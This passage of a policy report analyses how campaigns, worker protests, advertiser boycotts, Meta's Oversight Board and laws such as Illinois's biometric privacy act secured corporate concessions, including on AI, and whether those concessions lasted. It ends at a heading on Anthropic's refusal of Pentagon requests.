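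A former cage-free campaigner raises a different objection in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. One AI campaign had attacked companies' safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities developers test for and what they will do if they find them. Its advertisements quoted company leaders admitting that AI could end in catastrophe. The writer feared that executives would learn to stop talking about the danger and that companies would hesitate to publish a flawed safety policy if it drew more criticism than having none. Animal groups try to avoid this by praising partial steps. Mercy for Animals, for example, publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for promising better treatment of chickens, though the group presumably still had other complaints.

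Some commenters wanted more pressure. One suggested that different organisations could praise and attack the same company, and doubted that AI executives would fall silent, because doing so would let others dominate the public debate. Another explained that the group behind the advertisements saw no good behaviour to reward, because it believed the companies were already endangering everyone by building more powerful systems. The original writer answered that radical activism on an issue may make moderate reforms easier to accept, but that attacking a particular reform is unlikely to help it pass. The person who had doubted that too much pressure was harmful agreed and withdrew the comment.

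The egg campaigns offer some support for the worry that disclosure exposes companies to criticism. IHG and Unilever published regional figures, and campaigners used those figures against them. A company that reports only a global average gives its critics less to quote. The Humane League tries to offset this by naming companies that don't report progress as well as those that break their promises, and by also listing those that have kept them.

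## The Google walkout and the Hollywood writers' contract

Workers can stop a company's work themselves, which shoppers and animal-welfare groups cannot do. Google changed a policy after its staff walked out for part of one day in November 2018 over sexual harassment. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over artificial intelligence, and the film studios signed a contract.

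The Google dispute began on 25 October 2018, when the New York Times reported that the company had given Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, a $90 million exit package after finding a sexual misconduct complaint against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. According to Fortune (2018), Google's parent company had praised him when he left, and Google had never disclosed the complaint. A week after the Times report, about 20,000 people walked out of Google offices around the world, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Meyer (2018) reported that management had approved the protest. By Tufekci's reasoning, this approval made the walkout weaker evidence of the organisers' strength than an unauthorised strike of the same size.

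### What became of the demands

The first demand was an end to forced arbitration. Many American employers require new staff to agree to take any future claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearings are closed, and the agreement usually stops staff from bringing claims as a group. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated in 2018 that such clauses bound about 60 million workers, more than half of non-union private-sector workers.

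On 8 November chief executive Sundar Pichai made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment or assault. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Organizers of Google employee walkout call on tech community* (2018), the organisers called this insufficient because it covered only full-time employees and only those claims. In December they urged workers across the industry to make the same demand, and in January they campaigned on social media. In February 2019, after three months of organising as well as press coverage of the walkout, Google made arbitration optional for all its full-time employees' disputes. Companies that supplied Google with contract workers could still require those workers to arbitrate.

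The other demands did less well:

- Staff wanted a clear, safe and anonymous way to report misconduct, and the right to bring a colleague to meetings with human resources. Google promised a single reporting site and let people bring a companion.
- They wanted a public report on harassment. Google put more detail into a report for its own staff.
- They wanted a commitment to end inequality in pay and opportunity. Pichai restated the company's general commitment to diversity, without any new obligation on pay.
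- They wanted the chief diversity officer to report directly to the chief executive and advise the board, and they wanted an employee representative on the board. Google granted neither. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a majority of the shareholder votes, so staff could not win a seat by persuading other investors.

Google conceded changes to employment terms and procedures but refused the demands that would have let people outside management monitor it or vote on its decisions. Under the institutional theory, the refused demands were the ones most likely to protect the changes Google had conceded.

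Lawsuits later secured some changes that the walkout had not. In 2020 Alphabet, Google's parent company, settled claims by shareholders who accused its directors of mishandling misconduct. It agreed to end forced arbitration at its other companies too and to spend $310 million on diversity programmes over ten years. In 2022 Google paid $118 million to settle a claim by about 15,500 women who alleged unequal pay, and accepted outside review of its pay practices for three years. The pay case began in 2017, before the walkout.

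Most of the known organisers have since left Google. Two of them, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, said in April 2019 that managers had retaliated by reducing their roles. Google denied it, and both women left within months. Whether or not managers retaliated, the departures left Google without the employees who best remembered its promises and could check whether it kept them.

### The arbitration law of 2022

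President Joe Biden signed the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act on 3 March 2022. A 1925 statute generally requires American courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate, but the new act makes an exception for sexual harassment and assault. Someone who alleges either can choose to go to court, alone or with others, even if they agreed not to before the dispute arose. A judge decides whether the exception applies, and a company can't require an arbitrator to decide that instead.

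For these claims, the act turned Google's policy into a right that Google cannot withdraw. It also covers the contract workers whom Google's concession left out and applies to employers that never faced a protest. Enforcement doesn't depend on public attention, because a person with a claim has her own reason to sue and a lawyer may take the case for a share of the damages.

The technology protests played at most a supporting part in the bill to end forced arbitration of sexual harassment claims. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Lindsey Graham introduced an early version in December 2017, eleven months before the walkout, when the #MeToo movement and the former Fox News presenter Gretchen Carlson had already drawn attention to secret arbitration. Microsoft endorsed the bill that month and stopped requiring arbitration for harassment claims. After the walkout, some of its organisers campaigned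 at the federal level, according to a second article in the Los Angeles Times (2019), and the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats publicised the walkout's demands. But the bill that Google's campaigners went to Washington to support in February 2019 was much broader and would have ended forced arbitration for all employment and consumer claims. The House passed that bill twice, but the Senate never did. The narrower bill passed the House by 335 votes to 97.

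Google's example may still have helped the narrow bill pass, since business lobbyists had a harder time calling the clauses indispensable once large employers had dropped them. But no evidence suggests that the bill would have failed without it.

The part of Google's concession that no statute protects is a better test of the institutional theory. An engineer with a race discrimination claim can go to court only because Google stopped requiring arbitration in 2019. The company does not appear to have brought the requirement back, though it has no duty to publish its employment contracts. If it has not, this part of the concession has lasted more than seven years.

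That is modest evidence against the strict version of the theory. Google's concession changed the terms on which each person worked, so an employee who sued could probably have relied on it in court, which nobody could do with its principles on AI weapons. To reverse the concession, Google would also have to present a new clause to its whole workforce, and somebody would be bound to tell a reporter. Google might not save money by reversing it, because lawyers have learned to file thousands of arbitration claims at once, and the company has to pay a fee for each. In the earlier model's terms, k is small and p is close to one.

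### A union that cannot bargain

By late 2019 one group of Google's contract workers had voted to unionise, and other staff were trying out arrangements that might become a union, according to the same Los Angeles Times article. In January 2021 just over 200 employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America. It later grew to more than a thousand members, well under 1% of the workforce.

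An American employer must negotiate with a union only if most workers in a defined group have chosen it. The Alphabet Workers Union does not have majority support across Google, so the company can ignore its proposals and there is no contract to enforce. The union can still collect dues, pay staff, publicise complaints and help workers use the law that protects employees who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 2021 the staffing firm Modis suspended Shannon Wait, its employee at a Google data centre in South Carolina, and the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such cases. Google settled and posted a notice that workers there were free to discuss their pay.

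The union can also seek majorities in small groups of workers. In April 2023 contract workers for YouTube Music in Texas voted 41 to 0 to join. The labour board ruled that Google employed them jointly with the outsourcing firm Cognizant and had to bargain. Google refused and appealed. The workers lost their jobs in February 2024, when Cognizant's contract ended, without ever getting a negotiation.

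Under this report's definitions, the Alphabet Workers Union is a standing organisation with members inside the company. To penalise the company, however, it depends on publicity and on a federal agency whose remedies are slow.

### The writers' terms on AI

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates for film and television writers with all the major studios at once. If talks fail, its members can stop supplying scripts to the whole industry. In the spring of 2023 it asked the studios not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, not to use AI output as source material, and not to train AI on writers' work. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology. The WGA (2023) says the studios refused to engage on most of its proposals until the strike, which began on 2 May.

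The strike won the guild most of what it wanted on the use of AI in writing, but almost nothing on AI training. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the terms, which form Article 72 of the guild's main contract. AI is not a "writer", so its output is not "literary material", the category on which pay and credit depend. A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text to work from must disclose where the text came from. Studios cannot require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to produce a script, and writers who want to use one need the studio's consent.

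The clause on pay removes the reason to cheat. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so a studio could have used AI to produce a poor first draft and hired a writer to "rewrite" it. Article 72 treats the AI draft as if it did not exist. The writer gets at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for working without assigned material, and the draft can't reduce the writer's credit. A studio can still generate the draft, but doing so no longer saves money on the writer. In the model, this lowers k, the gain from breaking the spirit of the promise, and also raises the chance of a penalty.

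In its own summary, the guild states the terms more strongly than the contract does, writing that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". The contract does not flatly forbid studios to generate scripts with AI, but it does forbid publishing or exploiting AI text to evade these provisions. An arbitrator would have to decide what that covers. On training, Fortune (2023) pointed out that nothing stopped studios from using scripts they own. Both sides kept their existing legal rights on that issue.

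### Why the writers wanted arbitration

The writers depend on arbitration, which Google's staff walked out to protest, but the two processes differ in who controls them. *Arbitration*, from the Writers Guild of America East, describes the writers' process. The guild and the company pick a neutral arbitrator from a list in the contract, and if they can't agree, they take turns crossing off names until one is left. A guild lawyer presents the case. Nearly all cases reach a hearing within 18 months, compared with three to five years for a civil trial, and a decision can take another six months. The decision binds both sides, and a court can turn an unpaid award into a judgment.

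In addition to any court enforcement, a company that defies an award normally goes on the guild's strike list, and no member may then write for it or sell it a script until it complies. The unions in Bangladesh had no power to withhold something a brand needed every week.

The 2026 agreement, which WGA (2026) published in full, adds a duty to tell producers who may ask a writer for a rewrite, but states that this duty is not subject to arbitration. The AI terms have no such exception.

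It is harder to tell whether the AI terms work in practice. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* page, updated on 13 November 2026, lists letters to studios, support for bills and briefs in copyright cases, but no arbitration over Article 72. *Written By*, the guild's magazine, reported in 2025 that the guild had met separately with every major studio, as the contract provides, and had seen no evidence that any of them was using AI to generate scripts or assigning writers to AI material.

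The studios may be complying, but they also have their own reason to avoid AI scripts, since American copyright does not protect text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship, and a studio needs to own its films. Breaches could also go undetected, because a writer handed an undisclosed AI draft would have to recognise it, and one who needs the next job may not want to complain. Three years without a known breach is encouraging, but the promise may not yet have required the studios to give up much.

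A real dispute over AI terms arose in journalism. In 2024 the union at Politico, an American political news company, ratified a contract that required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that affected members' jobs, and to keep the tools under human oversight afterwards. Politico then launched two tools without following these rules, one that summarised live political events and one that wrote policy reports for subscribers. The union filed grievances, or formal complaints under the contract, in August 2024. An arbitrator ruled against Politico on 26 November 2025, and after months of talks the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

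That is the union's account, but the outcome is easy to check, and the case fits the institutional theory well. About 225 journalists got a company to withdraw products it had already launched. The ruling came 15 months after the complaint and rested on what the contract required. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that a national union campaign called "News Not Slop" started at about the time of the ruling. Publicity may therefore have helped in the later talks over the remedy.

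### Winning the contract again

The writers' contract expired on 1 May 2026. When an American labour contract runs out, the employer must usually keep most terms in place while talks continue, but its duty to arbitrate new disputes generally lapses. A union that fails to renew can therefore lose arbitration as a way to enforce the terms while they still apply.

The guild bargained from a weak position. Many members were struggling to find work, and few observers expected another strike, according to *'They're willing to fight.' WGA leaders brace for tough negotiations* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The studios had started making deals with AI companies. John August, who co-chaired the negotiating committee, told the newspaper that writers were "owed money" if studios used their work to generate AI output.

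The writers' guild and the studios surprised the industry by agreeing after about three weeks, PBS reported, and 90 percent of voting members ratified the deal. It keeps all the AI protections of 2023 and adds one, which applies when a studio is paid to license scripts for training a commercial, publicly available AI system. The studio must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask for a meeting to discuss the licence and any payment to writers.

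August's demand for money had become a right to discuss licensing. Studios must tell the guild only about licences for outside companies, so a studio that trains its own system or licenses scripts to an affiliate need not notify it. The A.V. Club judged in *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* that licensing would become only slightly more onerous. The law firm Jackson Lewis describes the guild's approach more favourably, as based on transparency and the ability to monitor. Notice has some value because a union can't demand a share of a deal it doesn't know about, but the guild may not be able to strike over a deal until the contract ends.

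The writers' next chance to negotiate will not come until May 2030. The contract runs for four years, one more than usual. According to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, the negotiators accepted the longer term to get the money their health fund needed. The studios agreed to contribute a projected $280 million more. Four years is a long time to leave AI terms unchanged, and the writers gave up an earlier chance to improve them to protect their health insurance.

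### The two disputes compared

| | Google's concession on arbitration | The studios' concession on AI |
|---|---|---|
| What critics demanded | No forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims, for staff and contractors | No AI-written scripts and no training of AI on writers' work |
| What the company conceded | Optional arbitration for harassment claims in 2018, and for all full-time employees' disputes in 2019 | Disclosure, full pay and credit, and no compulsory use of AI; no limit on training |
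| How long it has lasted | Apparently at least seven years | In text, at least three years; in practice, no known breach |
| What kept it going | Little to gain from reversal, and since 2022 a federal law for harassment claims | A contract, renewed in 2026, and perhaps little to gain from a breach |
| Who could enforce it at the start | Probably an individual employee, in court | The guild, through arbitration and its strike list |

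Google's concession has lasted longer than the studios', although it had weaker institutional backing for most of that time. This is consistent with the earlier model if, as seems likely, Google would have saved little by reversing it.

The walkout involved more people than the guild has members, yet Google gave its staff no continuing say. The writers got regular meetings, a right to information and a tribunal because the studios could not make most scripted films and series without them. Few technology workers have that leverage. Google could run for a day without a fifth of its staff, and its engineers had no union to pay them strike benefits or stop others from taking their places.

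The writers' bargaining power also varied, and the contract did not make up for that. According to the WGA's summary of the 2026 deal, every term that the negotiators did not amend carried over unchanged. The AI protections won during a 148-day strike therefore survived a year in which writers probably could not have won them again. Payment for AI training, which the writers had failed to get in 2023, still depended on their bargaining power, and in 2026 they secured only a meeting.

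## Facebook's advertiser boycott, its Oversight Board and the Illinois privacy law

About a thousand of Facebook's more than nine million advertisers stopped buying ads in July 2020. They were a small share of its customers, whereas the Hollywood studios could not replace their writers. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has also set up an oversight board and paid $650 million to settle claims under an Illinois privacy law. Comparing these three kinds of pressure on one company avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies, because Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the shareholder votes throughout and advertising brought in nearly all the revenue.

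### A month without a thousand advertisers

On 17 June 2020, three weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, civil rights organisations including the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), the NAACP and Color of Change asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July. The campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, started with no advertisers and had more than 400 two weeks later, according to WHYY's *Over 400 advertisers hit pause on Facebook, threatening $70 billion juggernaut*. By 7 July more than 1,000 companies had joined, including Unilever, Verizon, Starbucks and Coca-Cola.

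The organisers made ten demands. They wanted a senior executive with civil rights expertise, regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, and refunds for advertisers whose ads had appeared beside content that Facebook later removed. They also wanted Facebook to take down groups devoted to white supremacy, Holocaust denial or violent conspiracies, and to stop recommending such groups, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

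Facebook made its first concessions on 26 June, the day Unilever joined the boycott and Facebook's shares fell by more than 8 percent. Zuckerberg announced a wider ban on hateful advertisements, and labels for posts that broke the rules but were newsworthy enough to leave up. The company also agreed to an audit by an advertising industry body and created a senior civil rights post. Ethical Consumer, a British magazine, judged that Facebook had "sort of" made progress on the civil rights post, audits and refunds. KQED reported that the boycott's organisers met Zuckerberg on 7 July and called the meeting a disappointment.

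The Information, a technology news site, reported that Zuckerberg told staff the advertisers would soon be back and that Facebook would not change its policies over a threat to "a small percent of our revenue". The loss was indeed small. Facebook's 100 biggest advertisers spent $221.4 million in the first 29 days of July, 12 percent less than a year earlier, according to *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* (Hsu and Lutz, 2020). That is a drop of about $30 million, or 0.14 percent of the $21.5 billion that Facebook took in between July and September. Revenue grew 22 percent year over year in that quarter and 33 percent in the next. Facebook's shares had recovered by early July.

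Revenue might have grown even faster without the boycott, because the pandemic was pushing shops to sell online. But Facebook sells most of its advertising by auction, so when Coca-Cola stops bidding, the price drops a little and another advertiser buys the space. Hsu and Lutz concluded that the boycott may have hurt the company's reputation more than its income, as the boycott research would predict.

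The boycott's role in winning the concessions is less clear than their timing suggests. Civil rights auditors whom Facebook had hired in 2018 had asked for some of the same changes and were about to publish their final report. In October 2020 Facebook banned Holocaust denial, which the campaigners had wanted for years, but Zuckerberg attributed the decision to evidence of rising antisemitic violence. The ban appears to have survived the company's later rewriting of its speech rules. It is another lasting promise that was easy to keep, since it costs Facebook almost nothing and few politicians would publicly ask for its repeal.

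The organisers were permanent organisations, and ADL's *STOP HATE FOR PROFIT* claimed explicit commitments from many advertisers to join future pauses if Facebook ignored them. But to penalise Facebook again, the organisers would have had to persuade hundreds of advertisers to act together. That had become harder by 2025. In August 2024, the social network X had sued an advertisers' alliance over an alleged boycott, and the alliance shut down within days. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, no advertiser boycott of similar size followed.

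### What the Oversight Board can order

Zuckerberg proposed an independent body to review Facebook's decisions in 2018, while Congress was investigating the company over Russian posts during the 2016 election. The Oversight Board took its first cases in October 2020. Its members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, hear appeals from users and questions that Meta refers to them.

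A Board decision on a particular post binds Meta, unless carrying it out would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but can refuse. In 2023, for example, the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend his accounts.

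The same division applied in September 2026 to a faked video that showed a Scottish politician making an invented statement about refugees. Meta had left it up. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* found that the video was hate speech, and Meta said it would remove it. But the Board also called Meta's rules on AI-generated content fundamentally inadequate, and Meta only had to respond to that criticism, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). Since the Board decides at most a few dozen cases a year, nearly all its influence over what billions of people see has to come from its recommendations.

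The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 recommendations to Meta, of which 74 percent were implemented, in progress, or described by Meta as things it already did. That share therefore includes unfinished work and recommendations that changed nothing. People often overstate how many Meta has adopted. For example, MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the company implemented about 75 percent of more than 300.

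Meta's own records give a better idea of the pace. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. An appendix by Meta gives the status of the 89 it was still tracking: 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term, and two would get no further updates. The 21 completed don't give an overall success rate, because the other 237 had presumably left the list earlier, some after Meta had carried them out. Still, this record is more than a ceremonial committee would produce, and McDonnell, King and Soule had no comparable record for the corporate committees they studied.

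Meta finances the Board through a trust that it cannot revoke, so it can't take money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it can decline to add more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 co-chair Paolo Carozza announced funding through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, but did not give the amount. Reuters put the amount at $13 million, less than half the earlier yearly minimum. According to Quartz (2026), Meta had transferred only half of that while talks about the Board's future continued.

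The Oversight Board is only partly an institutional mechanism. It can detect some broken commitments, but its rulings on individual posts are effective only as long as Meta chooses to honour them. If Meta stopped, the Board would have to rely on bad publicity, because it has no strike list like the writers' and no arbitrator like the Bangladeshi unions'.

### After the 2024 election

On 7 January 2025, two months after Donald Trump won back the presidency, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, in which it paid outside news organisations to check posts and showed the posts they rated false to fewer people. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, which users write and rate. It also relaxed its rules on speech about immigration and gender, and limited automatic enforcement mostly to illegal material and severe violations.

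Meta gave two main reasons, saying that fact-checkers had shown political bias in what they chose to check and that its own systems removed too many harmless posts. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Zuckerberg also called the election "a cultural tipping point" towards free speech. When asked, Trump said Meta was "probably" responding to his past threats against Zuckerberg.

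The fact-checking programme was itself a concession, which Facebook made in December 2016 after an outcry over false stories during that year's election. Nobody outside the company could make Facebook continue it, yet it lasted eight years, longer than a simple version of the fading-attention model would predict. Fading attention doesn't explain its end very well either, because misinformation was still a prominent subject in 2025. The objectors had changed, and within a few months keeping the programme had become much riskier for Facebook because it could cause a conflict with a president who considered it censorship.

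The Board did not control these changes. On the day of the announcement it welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking, but in April 2025 it criticised Meta for changing its rules "hastily" and without showing that it had examined the effects on human rights. It made 17 recommendations, several of them on the new rules, which stayed in force while Meta considered its reply.

The Board had more warning in 2026, when Meta asked which countries to leave out of its planned expansion of Community Notes abroad. The Board advised that notes could cause harm in repressive states, in countries with large disinformation networks and around risky elections. In September, after Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, the Oversight Board (2026) credited the company with following its advice to test before expanding. But the Board had not received the first report it had requested, on how Meta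 would judge the risks in each country. It also objected that notes often rely on professional fact-checks. Meta had told the Board that the two programmes served different purposes, yet it was considering replacing fact-checking in the region with notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

A month later Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, just as it was holding demonstrations across the country. Meta apologised and said an automated system had misread a spike in the account's activity. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), the Board said that a programme giving prominent accounts extra review should have covered No Kings, which would probably have prevented the error. The Board could only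 publish a statement, whereas Brazil's electoral court that same week doubled a daily fine on Meta for disobeying an order about how it displayed political content.

The Board and a regulator both worked on appeals in 2026, which allows a closer comparison. In June the Board recommended clearer explanations for people whose accounts Meta had disabled, and human review of hard cases. In November Meta employees told the Guardian that the company had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their size, and that users found it harder to reach someone who could reverse a mistake. Meta answered that in its own tests its newest systems made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026).

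Five days after the Guardian's report, the European Commission secured commitments from Meta on its complaint systems under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Users who challenge a decision will be able to explain why they disagree and attach evidence. People reporting illegal content will no longer need up to 20 clicks. Meta has four months to comply. TV3's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES* reported that the Commission had made the commitments binding, though Kirby (2026) of Dow Jones described that step as a proposal. The Commission's demands are narrower than the Board's and apply only in Europe. Securing the commitments also took a long time, as the Commission had made its preliminary findings in October 2025.

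### A law that lets people sue

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers worried about who would get their prints. The law requires companies to publish a policy on how long they keep biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Before collecting any, they must tell people why and get their written consent. If a company collects someone's data without consent, that person can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or more if the actual harm was greater.

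In 2010 Facebook began scanning users' photos and suggesting the names of people in them. Three Illinois residents sued in 2015. Because the state's privacy law already set damages for each person, their lawyers did not need the public to care about photo tagging. Even at the lower amount the law allowed, $1,000 per person, damages for the nearly seven million people in the eventual class would have come to about $7 billion.

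Facebook argued that nobody had suffered real harm, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2019. The company then offered $550 million, which the judge thought too little, and finally agreed to pay $650 million in a settlement approved in early 2021. Facebook paid people in a single state more than 20 times what its biggest advertisers had withheld during the boycott, over a feature that few newspapers still covered.

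In November 2021 the company announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete more than a billion face templates, the numerical descriptions it used to recognise people. The settlement required changes to default settings and the deletion of some Illinois templates, but not a worldwide shutdown. Facebook had other reasons to do it. In 2019 it had paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion over a range of privacy violations, and agreed to get consent before using face recognition. A former employee, Frances Haugen, had just released thousands of internal documents, and the company was facing some of the worst publicity in its history. It cited public concern and unclear regulation when it announced the shutdown. It also earned little from photo tagging, so it had little revenue to lose. The lawsuit was probably the largest single cause, but we can't prove that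 from the timing.

Texas has had a similar law since 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The state first sued Facebook in February 2022, three months after the company announced the shutdown, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The Texas settlement was larger than the one in Illinois, but Illinois residents, who did not need an official to act for them, had sued seven years before Texas did.

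The best evidence of what these laws do came in October 2024, when Meta began testing face recognition again to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. Reuters reported that Meta would leave Illinois and Texas out of the trial, along with Britain, the European Union and South Korea. Since the company, product and timing were the same across the United States, neither Meta's values nor the level of public attention can easily explain why it offered the feature in every state except those two.

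By then Illinois had weakened its law. In 2023 its supreme court had ruled that a company broke the law each time it scanned someone, not just the first time. At $1,000 or more per scan, an employee who clocked in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year for five years could claim at least $2.5 million. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Businesses lobbied for a change, and in August 2024 the governor signed an amendment that limits each person to one award for repeated scans by the same method, which cut the minimum claim in this example to $1,000.

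The amendment protected employers far more than it protected Meta, whose liability came from the number of people it scanned. An earlier proposal might have ended the Facebook case. In 2016 the state senator who had sponsored the original act proposed exempting data taken from photographs, but he shelved the idea after privacy groups objected. A law like this can impose penalties without public attention, but it still needs people to defend it when the legislature reconsiders it.

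### Face recognition in glasses

Meta considered face recognition for its first camera-equipped glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical problems and ethical questions. On 13 February 2026 Kashmir Hill and colleagues reported in the New York Times that the company was again planning the feature, now called "Name Tag", which would identify people the wearer looked at. An internal document from Reality Labs, the division that makes the glasses, described launching in a "dynamic political environment" in which groups likely to attack Meta would have "their resources focused on other concerns". Biometric Update (2026) and The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses* quote the sentence identically. Meta told reporters that it was still considering its options.

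Outsiders seldom see a company's own reasoning about public attention. The plan in the document is timed around changes in the likely reaction, as the earlier model assumes. The document is also more specific than the model. Its author was worried about organised groups with limited staff, and apparently not about the general public. The plan would do less to avoid an Illinois lawsuit, because people there have five years to sue, so someone whose face Meta scanned in a busy month of 2026 could still bring a claim in 2031.

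More than 70 groups demanded in April that Meta drop facial recognition from its smart glasses, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. In June, WIRED magazine found dormant code for the feature in an app on more than 50 million phones. Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. EFF, a digital-rights group, confirmed the removal but doubted that it was permanent, and called for more laws that let individuals sue.

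The speed of the removal is evidence for the effect of public controversy, since the Illinois law had not stopped Meta from building the system or putting it on people's phones. Enforcing the law now depends on WIRED's discovery, which two families cite in a proposed class action filed in Illinois in September. They accuse Meta of extracting faceprints from Facebook and Instagram photographs without consent. Meta says the suit has no merit, that it has shipped nothing to consumers and that it is not building a universal face database, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026). The families will have to prove that the scanning happened. They also claim that AI image generators hold biometric data in their internal numbers, which Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* describes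 as an untested legal theory.

Facial recognition in glasses may be a harder test than photo tagging, because Meta hopes to sell the glasses in large numbers and could lose customers to a rival that identifies faces. The 2021 shutdown covered Facebook's tagging system, and Meta made no promise about future products, so launching the feature would not strictly break its word. In February EPIC (2026) asked the FTC to step in, but the president appoints the commissioners who would decide. In Illinois, a wearer would have no practical way to get written consent from every stranger in view, and a million unlawful scans of different people would cost at least $1 billion even under the narrower law. Meta could avoid most of that liability by switching the feature off there, as it did with its 2024 trial, but people in states without such a law would still depend on public outcry to protect them.

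## Staff and user protest over military AI contracts

After staff protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. No law like the Illinois privacy act required it to keep that promise, and it dropped it in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had to decide what the Pentagon could do with their AI models. Staff at OpenAI and Google protested because their companies agreed to the Pentagon's requests, while Anthropic angered the government by refusing.

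### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, because its analysts had far more video than they could watch. Google supplied some of the AI. Many of its employees learned of the work only in early 2018, from colleagues and then from the press. They wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and to publish and enforce a policy that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 employees, close to 5 percent of the staff, signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned.

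On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would let the contract lapse in 2019. Pichai published the AI principles six days later. They ruled out weapons, other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' health care. The employees had asked for an enforced ban on all technology for war, but Google adopted a narrower ban and gave nobody the job of enforcing it.

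In October 2018 Google pulled out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway. Still, Beatrice Nolan of Fortune writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that the backlash made Google wary of any project for the American defence industry. Other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir, took over the Maven work.

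### How Google narrowed the pledge and then dropped it

The words "principal purpose" did not rule out cloud contracts, because a cloud service can hold payroll records or targeting data and nobody could say that its principal purpose was to injure people. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which succeeded the one Google had declined to bid for. Some employees protested against Nimbus for years. After sit-ins at its offices in April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count.

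None of these contracts clearly broke the wording of Google's 2018 promise. But outsiders could not see what the customers did with the service, so they cannot tell how long Google kept the promise in practice.

Google removed the list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained why in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI as geopolitics grew more complex, and that democracies should lead. They therefore wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any application.

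The timing suggests that other factors may also have mattered, even if that argument is right. Rivalry with China was not new in February 2025, and Russia had invaded Ukraine three years earlier. But President Trump had just returned to office, and the Pentagon was about to start buying general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, Google was one of four companies to win Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

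The pledge is difficult to reconcile with the strict theory that only institutions make concessions last. Google kept it for years, even though the controversy had died down by 2019 and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Perhaps it lasted because skilled engineers were scarce and many of them remembered Maven, which would make the staff an informal enforcer. It may also have lasted because Google had interpreted it so narrowly that it no longer restricted much. If so, the company needed to delete it only once the military wanted the AI itself and not just computing power. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, because the evidence would be in Google's internal records.

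### Anthropic refuses

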